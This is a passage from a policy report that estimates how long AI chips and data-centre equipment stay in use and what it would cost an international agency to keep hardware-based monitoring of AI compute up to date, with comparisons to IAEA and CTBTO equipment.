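Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's cut partly reversed an increase from five years to six that it had made a year earlier. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, Amazon attributed the cut to faster technology development, particularly in AI. The cut added $1.4 billion to Amazon's 2025 costs, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Hudson Labs also reports that Meta's change reduced its costs by $2.92 billion. Meta has also extended the life of some non-AI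 servers to seven years, according to CTech.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused these four companies and Oracle of overestimating the useful life of their computing equipment. *The Useful Life Question* (shittysits) reports his estimates that they would understate their costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Meta's reported earnings for 2028 would be 20.8% too high. Fortune (2026) describes a similar argument by the investment manager Chris Brightman, who contrasts AI hardware with the steel mills and railways of earlier booms, which companies wrote off over 40 to 45 years.

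The sums are large because the companies own so much equipment. At the end of 2025, Meta owned servers and network equipment that had cost $98.0 billion. Spread over 5.5 years, that cost is $17.8 billion a year, but over three years it would be $32.7 billion a year.

Burry pointed to Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years. A new model lowers the value of older chips but doesn't stop them from working, so the length of the cycle doesn't determine how long a chip lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys rose by about 45% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a buyer could match a three-year-old chip for about a third of its original price, while a company depreciating it evenly over six years would still value it at half. The gain was only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as Blackwell took over, so companies that bought Hopper chips late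 in the generation lost value fastest.

The critics therefore have a reasonable case about the value of the chips, at least if supply is good enough for buyers to choose freely between old and new. But a monitoring agency is concerned with how much the chips can compute. A chip that has lost two thirds of its value can still do as many calculations as when it was installed, so an agreement that limits computing power would have to cover it.

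### How long chips stay in use

You et al. estimate that an Nvidia accelerator typically lasts three to six years. The range is wide because owners rarely publish retirement dates, and because they may retire a chip either when it fails or when a replacement would be more useful.

Breakdowns are common in large clusters. While training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips. About 220 of them came from a faulty chip or its memory, an annual rate of about nine faults per 100 chips. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, about 62% would still be working after five years. The real share is probably higher, because technicians can reset or repair many faulty units and because failures are more common when a cluster is new (the first part of the "bathtub curve"). Wear could later push the rate up again, but 54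 days is too short to show whether it does.

Replacing failed chips creates work for the agency even if the cluster stays the same size. At a failure rate of 9% a year, technicians would remove about four chips a day for repair or replacement. The agency would need a way to record each removal, or an owner could claim that a missing chip had failed.

Several owners have reported steady demand for old chips. Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, said in November 2025 that its A100s, a 2020 design, were fully booked. He also said that when one customer's contract for H100s ended, another customer took them at 95% of the original price. Intrator has an interest in long lifespans, because CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips. But Google said the same month that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were in full use. Microsoft kept renting out machines based on Nvidia's V100 until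 September 2025, about seven years after introducing them.

Electricity costs help explain why owners keep old chips. An A100 uses up to 400 watts, and a data centre's total power use is roughly twice that of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an A100 costs about 8 cents an hour, or $700 a year. The owner will want to keep the chip as long as its rental income covers electricity and a share of staff and repair costs.

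This changes if the site has no power to spare, because every old chip uses power that a better one could use. Nvidia said in July 2026 that a Rubin rack produces about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per megawatt as its Blackwell predecessor (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Nvidia presumably chose a comparison that favours Rubin, but even a threefold gain would be a strong reason to remove working equipment. But an older building may lack the liquid cooling that a Rubin rack needs, and its owner may find it cheaper to keep the old chips and build elsewhere.

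An agency would therefore be unwise to assume that chips will be retired on schedule. Planning for a three-year life would leave it without support for many chips still running, and planning for eight years would mean paying for monitors that last longer than their chips.

### How fast coverage would fall behind

Growth in AI computing capacity is a bigger problem than the retirement of old chips. In October 2026, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

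Suppose an agency could monitor every AI chip sold so far, but none sold later. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and have done so for long enough, the total ever sold grows at the same rate. After *t* years, today's chips make up this share of it:

share = 1 / 2.5*ᵗ*

That is 1/2.5, or 40%, after one year and 1/6.25, or 16%, after two. The result depends heavily on growth, as the table shows.

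| Yearly growth of the total | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| **2.5-fold** | **40%** | **16%** | **6%** | **1%** |

The calculation assumes that past growth was steady, but sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. This makes little difference now because chips sold before 2024 are a small part of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a growth rate of 2.6-fold for total computing capacity over a recent year. At that rate, today's chips would make up 38% of total capacity after one year instead of 40%.

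Future growth is much less certain. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin. Coverage would fall quickly even if sales stopped growing. Sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year and now add about 92% of the existing total each year. If they stayed at that level, today's chips would make up 52% of the total after one year and 35% after two.

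The calculation also assumes that no chip is retired. Retirements would lower the agency's share of the chips still running, because the chips it monitors are the oldest. If owners retired a tenth of today's chips within a year and none of the new ones, the share would be 37.5%. The calculation further assumes that every chip starts work on the day it is sold, and that peak speed on 8-bit calculations, the measure Epoch AI uses, reflects what a chip can do in practice.

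Coverage would fall more slowly if the agency counted chips instead of computing power, because newer chips are more powerful. For example, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. However, a chip count would give an A100 the same weight as a newer, more powerful Rubin.

An agency would do better to cover a whole generation, including the units sold later. Epoch AI found that older generations of Nvidia chips tended to fall below half of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips about four years after their introduction. The A100's generation made up 47% in early 2024, a little under four years after its first shipments. The decline may now be faster. By October 2025, three years after the first Hopper shipments, Nvidia had sold about four million Hopper chips outside China.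 That was roughly a quarter of the world's total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. This share is not strictly comparable with the 47%, because the world total includes other companies' chips.

Either way, slow development would reduce coverage. The IAEA needed about four and a half years to develop and approve its DCM-14 camera system. If an agency took as long to produce a monitor that fitted only chips already sold, by the time it was ready those chips would make up less than 2% of all the computing power ever sold. For coverage to keep up, manufacturers would have to build monitoring into new chips, or at least leave room for it.

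### Parts of a data centre that last longer

Other parts of a data centre are replaced less often than the chips. The table uses company accounts where possible, but the lives of transformers and cabling are rough figures for such equipment in general.

| Equipment | Approximate life |
|---|---|
| AI servers | 5 to 6 years in company accounts |
| Amazon's heavy equipment | 10 to 13 years |
| Cabling installed in the building | 15 to 25 years |
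| Transformers and switchgear | 30 to 40 years |
| Amazon's buildings | Up to 40 years |

AI servers last about as long as the shore electronics at the CTBTO's hydrophone stations. Data-centre buildings and transformers last longer than the hydrophones are meant to. Leases also suggest that companies expect to keep sites for a long time. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), Meta lists $182.9 billion of leases that have not yet begun, mostly for data centres, with terms of up to 30 years. If servers are replaced every six years, a building leased for 30 years would house five generations of them.

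A monitor attached to the building could therefore stay in place while the servers changed. A camera at the loading bay could still record racks arriving and leaving, whatever chips they contained. A meter at the site's connection to the electricity grid could also stay, because the grid would still supply alternating current even if the racks switched to 800-volt direct current.

The fibre between buildings can serve several generations of chips, but owners often replace the cables and switches inside a cluster along with the chips, because each generation needs faster connections. A device that monitored traffic inside a cluster would therefore become obsolete nearly as fast as the servers.

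The agency would also have new sites to equip. The largest AI data centres now go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But Meta, at least, is adding buildings more slowly than the equipment inside them. The original cost of all the buildings it owned rose by 18% in 2025, while that of its servers and network equipment rose by 43%.

The agency learns less when it monitors from further away. A grid meter can show that a site is using 100 megawatts, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The agency would also have to reinterpret the readings as chips improved. If Nvidia's figure for Rubin is right, a site that replaced its Blackwell racks with Rubin ones could produce ten times as much output with no change on the meter.

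## What monitoring AI hardware would cost to keep current

No treaty monitors AI chips yet, so there is no maintenance record to compare with those of the CTBTO and the IAEA. Researchers have mostly studied whether the proposed devices would work, not what they would cost to maintain. But their published development times, prices and technical limits give a rough idea of which devices would be hard to keep current.

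### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed using firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, to save occasional snapshots of the neural network in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records that let inspectors check how each snapshot was produced. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large unmonitored stock.

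In January 2024 the research organization RAND described chips that need a regular licence to keep working, and the think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The first modules would only have to show evidence of tampering, and later chip generations could add stronger protection. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) dealt more directly with change by proposing "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would rely on a small processor that decision-makers could reprogram "without retooling the hardware".

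Two long studies followed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) turned the memo's idea into an engineering plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compared functions built into chips with separate devices and with methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

More recently, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only four include verification functions on the chip and four include separate devices that monitor it. Most of these agreements would therefore use some types of equipment that the IAEA already maintains.

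### Functions built into the chip

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software. If that software logs the chip's work and signs the log with a secret key, an inspector can check what the chip has done.

Manufacturers can fix many faults in these functions with new firmware, but not flaws in the circuits or in firmware stored permanently in the chip at the factory. To illustrate the possible cost, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is more than 800 times the CTBTO's 2025 budget. This is an extreme case, because an agency could keep the flawed chips and rely more on other devices.

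New functions also take a long time to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. They could be used for other work for longer.

Checking a chip's location is the built-in function closest to becoming a legal requirement. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip signs its reply with a key that proves its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The method would work for every future chip, but each new model would need software to answer the server.

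The servers used to verify the location of AI chips are fairly cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a lower figure of under $1 million to set up and maintain a software-based system for several years. That is plausible only if existing servers can handle most of the verification, as Google's cloud servers did in a demonstration on H100s.

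In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described a comparison of methods for checking the location of chips. Of the methods the centre reviewed, only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In each of more than ten million simulated scenarios, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

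The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, would require exported chips to have such a safeguard. The original version allowed 180 days to introduce the safeguard. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that allows up to a year and accepts alternatives such as periodic inspections. In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation.

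The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia had already announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. An agency that could use a function Nvidia maintains for paying customers would have little to maintain itself. But it would lose the function if Nvidia dropped it, as the IAEA lost its film cameras when amateurs switched to video.

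A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Monitoring what chips do requires additional equipment.

### Add-on security modules

In the flexible-guarantee design, a small "guarantee processor" checks what the AI chip is doing and signs a statement that the chip has kept to the rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. If someone opens it, the device erases its secret keys and may also disable the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that one processor and one enclosure could serve several chips.

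The module's lifespan depends on where it sits. A passive sensor can stay the same as the chip gets faster, but a module that all the chip's data must pass through has to keep up, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to need upgrades more often. They still favour this second design for its security, and suggest building it into the network card, which other companies can make. Current cards handle up to 800 gigabits a second, and Petrie and Aarne's plan already allows for 1,600.

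The enclosure would make repairs harder. While training Llama 3, Meta recorded a fault rate of about nine per 100 chips a year. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have six or seven faults a year. If each fault needed a technician, someone would have to open, check and reseal the rack about every eight weeks.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips instead. If every fault permanently disabled a chip, a rack would need about 116 chips at the start to have 72 working after five years. If technicians could clear nine faults in ten without opening the rack, about 76 would be enough. The share of faults that need hands-on repair could therefore affect the budget more than the price of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne list maintenance frequency among the questions engineers still have to investigate.

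A major development programme would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million. The tasks involved add up to roughly 42 to 92 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. If the modules fit easily into existing hardware, deployment could take two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for the chip designers. One early prototype measures a chip's power use but is far from being a finished module.

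### Network monitors

A network tap copies a random sample of the data that chips exchange, so that a trusted computer can check it against the work the owner has declared. A tap between neighbouring chips records the most data, but would last little longer than the chips. The connections it monitors are often proprietary or share a package with the chip, so Baker and colleagues expect that tapping all the traffic would require redesigned hardware.

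A tap further from the chip could last longer but would miss more of the traffic. On an H100, the links to neighbouring chips carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as the connection that leads to the wider network.

Encryption adds to the upkeep. If the owner encrypts the traffic, the tap needs the key, and it needs an update whenever the encryption method changes. A module could encrypt the traffic instead, but this uses computing power for as long as the system runs. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that on an H100 this would take the equivalent of 0.5% of the chip's capacity for the connection to the wider network, 3% for the links between chips and 11% for all traffic to and from memory.

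### Computers that re-run samples of work

An agency could also check a declaration by repeating part of the work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The agency would pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them on computers that both sides had secured, and see whether the result roughly matched the later copy. It could check a sample of the model's answers in the same way.

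The results depend partly on the hardware, so the agency would ideally own some chips of every model in use. Simulating one chip on another is impractical except on a very small scale. A specialist told Baker and colleagues that simulation takes around 10,000 times as much computing. The owner could instead convert its code to run on the agency's chips, which would replace some of the hardware upkeep with software work.

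To repeat 0.1% of the work of a million chips, the agency would need about 1,000 chips of its own. If each cost $30,000 and lasted five years, they would cost $6 million a year. If the million chips were spread evenly over eight models, the agency would need 125 of each, with spares and software for all eight. It couldn't retire a model until every owner had stopped using it, and it might need to keep a few chips even longer to check old records.

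These computers would need less development than the other devices, because the agency could buy the same chips as the owners. They would also become obsolete at about the same time as the chips they check. But the agency would have to secure each new set and compete with much richer buyers for new chips.

### Cameras, seals and power meters

Seals on server enclosures and cameras that watch technicians would age much as the IAEA's do, whatever chips the enclosures held. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI hardware would take two to ten person-years of work, with results in one to three years.

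Recalibrating a power meter for each new chip model would take more work. The share of a chip's capacity in use varies from below 1% to around 90%, and Baker and colleagues explain that there is no simple way to calculate the amount of computation from power use. Engineers would have to run known tasks on each model and record the results.

The cost depends more on the number of meters than on their lifespan. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. One meter per chip would mean more than 360 times as many devices as all the equipment the IAEA had in mid-2025. One per rack would mean about 280,000 meters, or five times the IAEA's total, if every rack held 72 chips. If a chip meter cost $50 and a rack meter $500 (both invented prices), and each lasted five years, the chip meters would cost $202 million a year and the rack meters $28 million. Rack meters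 would also be less precise, so more undeclared work could go unnoticed.

### What would need approval again

No international agency has approved equipment of this kind. The table shows what the designs suggest would need a new review.

| Device | After a new chip model | After a firmware or software change |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in functions | The whole security design | The new firmware |
| Add-on module | Its fit, cooling and connection to the chip | The rules it checks and its own software |
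| Network tap | Its speed, connectors and expected traffic | Data formats and encryption |
| Re-run computers | A new set of matching chips | How closely repeated results should match |
| Power meter | Its calibration | Its calibration, if power use changes |
| Camera or seal | Usually nothing, unless the rack changes | Only its own updates |

New hardware would be the slowest to approve, because rival governments would both need to trust it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the governments agree on one simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. If 1% of the devices were altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many devices there were in total. They would have to repeat the inspection for each new hardware version, but not for a software update.

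Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept new software only after a set number of governments or other parties have signed it. Small changes could need fewer signatures than large ones. To make owners install updates, each device could require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest acceptable software version. If licences lasted three months, an owner could delay a security fix for up to three months.

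Monitoring hardware could need many security fixes. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024, or about one a week. No single device would need a fix for all of them, but if governments took months to approve each update, known flaws would remain unfixed in the meantime.

### The cost of late approval

Suppose the equipment for monitoring one chip model costs *C*, the chips last *L* years, and approval comes *q* years after they start work. Then

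cost per monitored year = *C* / (*L* − *q*)

and the share of the chips' life that goes unmonitored is *q*/*L*. The table uses an invented cost of $10 million and a life of five years.

| Delay | Cost per monitored year | Share of life unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 million | 0% |
| 1 year | $2.5 million | 20% |
| **2 years** | **$3.3 million** | **40%** |
| 3 years | $5.0 million | 60% |
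| 4 years | $10.0 million | 80% |

The total cost is $10 million in every row, but the agency gets less monitoring for it. The years without monitoring are also the earliest ones, when the chips make up their largest share of the world's computing power.

The IAEA's past development times would be far too long for monitoring AI chips that are retired after five years. The DCM-14 camera system took about four and a half years to develop, which would leave only about six months of monitoring, at a cost of $20 million a year. The current camera took nine years, so the chips would have been retired four years before the equipment was ready.

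The formula overstates the lost monitoring time for a model that stays on sale for a while. If sales were spread evenly over two years and approval came at the end of that period, the average chip would miss one year of monitoring instead of two. A longer chip life would also reduce the share of time lost. If the chips lasted eight years, a two-year delay would leave 25% of their life unmonitored, and the cost would be about $1.7 million per monitored year.

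An agreement could avoid the gap by banning chips until their monitors were ready. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which owners switch off hardware that inspectors cannot verify. Delays would then leave chips idle. A $30,000 chip with a five-year life would lose $12,000 of its value during a two-year wait, even under straight-line depreciation. Owners would have a strong incentive to speed up approval, but also to press for it before the tests were finished.

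### Which nuclear lessons carry over

Early approval would probably help most. If a monitor took four and a half years to develop but work began three years before the chip went on sale, the delay would fall to 18 months and the cost to $2.9 million per monitored year. Chip designers would have to share their plans well in advance, which they may resist. Governments could start on prototypes without those plans, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats designing and prototyping as a priority.

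Monitors would still need testing before installation, even with an early start. The IAEA installed its DCM-14 cameras before discovering that radiation disrupted them. Heat is a more likely problem for a monitor inside an AI server, since a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts.

An agency could also begin with simple equipment and add the rest later. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests staged deadlines for US export rules, because some functions are nearly ready and others need years of research. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that could be in place within about a year. Adding equipment in stages would mean running old and new equipment side by side, as the IAEA did with its cameras, but that seems better than having no monitoring in the meantime.

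Standard interfaces would let one module work with several generations of chips. If the $10 million design could work with a second chip model using a $2 million adapter, it would cost $1.2 million a year over ten years instead of $2 million. A suitable standard already exists for a plug-in security and management module, which technicians can replace without changing the main circuit board. But Nvidia's version for its NVL72 racks is 10% smaller than the standard, though it keeps the same electrical connections. A monitor of standard size might not fit, so an agreement would need to bind chip designers to the interface, or at least require them to give notice of changes.

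Spares would be easier to manage than in the nuclear networks. If 2% of 100,000 modules failed each year, an agency would need about 16,000 spares to support them for eight years, compared with 60,000 for 30 years. It could reasonably buy all 16,000 while the factory was still making the module. Batteries would still age in storage, and each spare would need up-to-date software and keys before use.

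Staggered renewal needs little planning because owners already buy new chips every year. But it wouldn't protect an agency from a flaw shared by every module. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in a device and accepting the result that at least two of them produce. This would also help if one manufacturer ended support, although the agency would have to maintain three products.

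A protected replacement fund would still be useful, but a fixed yearly payment would soon be too small. Replacing 100,000 modules that cost $1,000 each and last five years costs $20 million a year, and doubling the number of modules would double that. The fund's income should rise with the number of modules. Even then, the fund couldn't pay to replace millions of chips if a flaw made that necessary, which is a strong argument for keeping the monitor separate from the chip.

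The lesson about funded upkeep applies most to software. A permanent team of 20 engineers at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Over ten years that would be $60 million, as much as a mid-sized version of the development programme. Without the team, nobody would be ready to fix the flaws that researchers keep finding. Germany's lifetime support for the IAEA's current camera is a good precedent.

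### Where the comparison fails

Unlike seismic waves, AI chips change constantly, and their owners can also try to mislead a monitor by changing how they use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes highly capable AI systems among the new threats to verification, so the agency might need to update its defences even if the chips stayed the same.

The amount of computing that needs monitoring could also change, because developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability as AI methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more organizations could then break an agreement, which would make enforcement more expensive. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could prevent violations indefinitely, and see it partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. If they are right, a 20-year replacement plan like the CTBTO's would make little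 sense for most AI monitors.

In other respects, AI sites would be much easier to maintain. A large data centre has roads, backup power and technicians on site, whereas the CTBTO needed three ships to rebuild its station at Crozet and had to work within the short southern summer. A replacement part could often arrive within a day. The agency would still depend on the owner or government to let its staff in, as the IAEA has in Iran.

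The agency would also have few sites to monitor, as long as it limited itself to the largest. Epoch AI has identified facilities that hold 15% of the 20.2 million chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Many of the rest may be in smaller data centres, which would need more travel per chip.

The industry's wealth supports the view that upkeep would be a minor expense. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might tolerate an added cost of 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported it. If monitors added 1% to the $98.0 billion cost of Meta's servers and network equipment and lasted 5.5 years, they would cost about $178 million a year, which is a small sum for Meta but more than the CTBTO's 2025 budget.

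Published estimates put the cost of servers for location checks at between 12 and 62 cents a year for each of the 20.2 million chips, which suggests a much lighter burden than critics expect. Tech Policy Press, for example, argues that tracking chips at scale would require vast infrastructure. This objection is stronger for devices that monitor what chips do, because they need more hardware and more frequent approval.

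Even for those devices, the purchase price may not be the largest cost. If owners had to keep new chips switched off until their monitors were approved, a one-month delay would waste about 1.7% of a chip's five-year life. That alone would use up most of the 1% to 2% that Petrie and Aarne think owners would normally accept.
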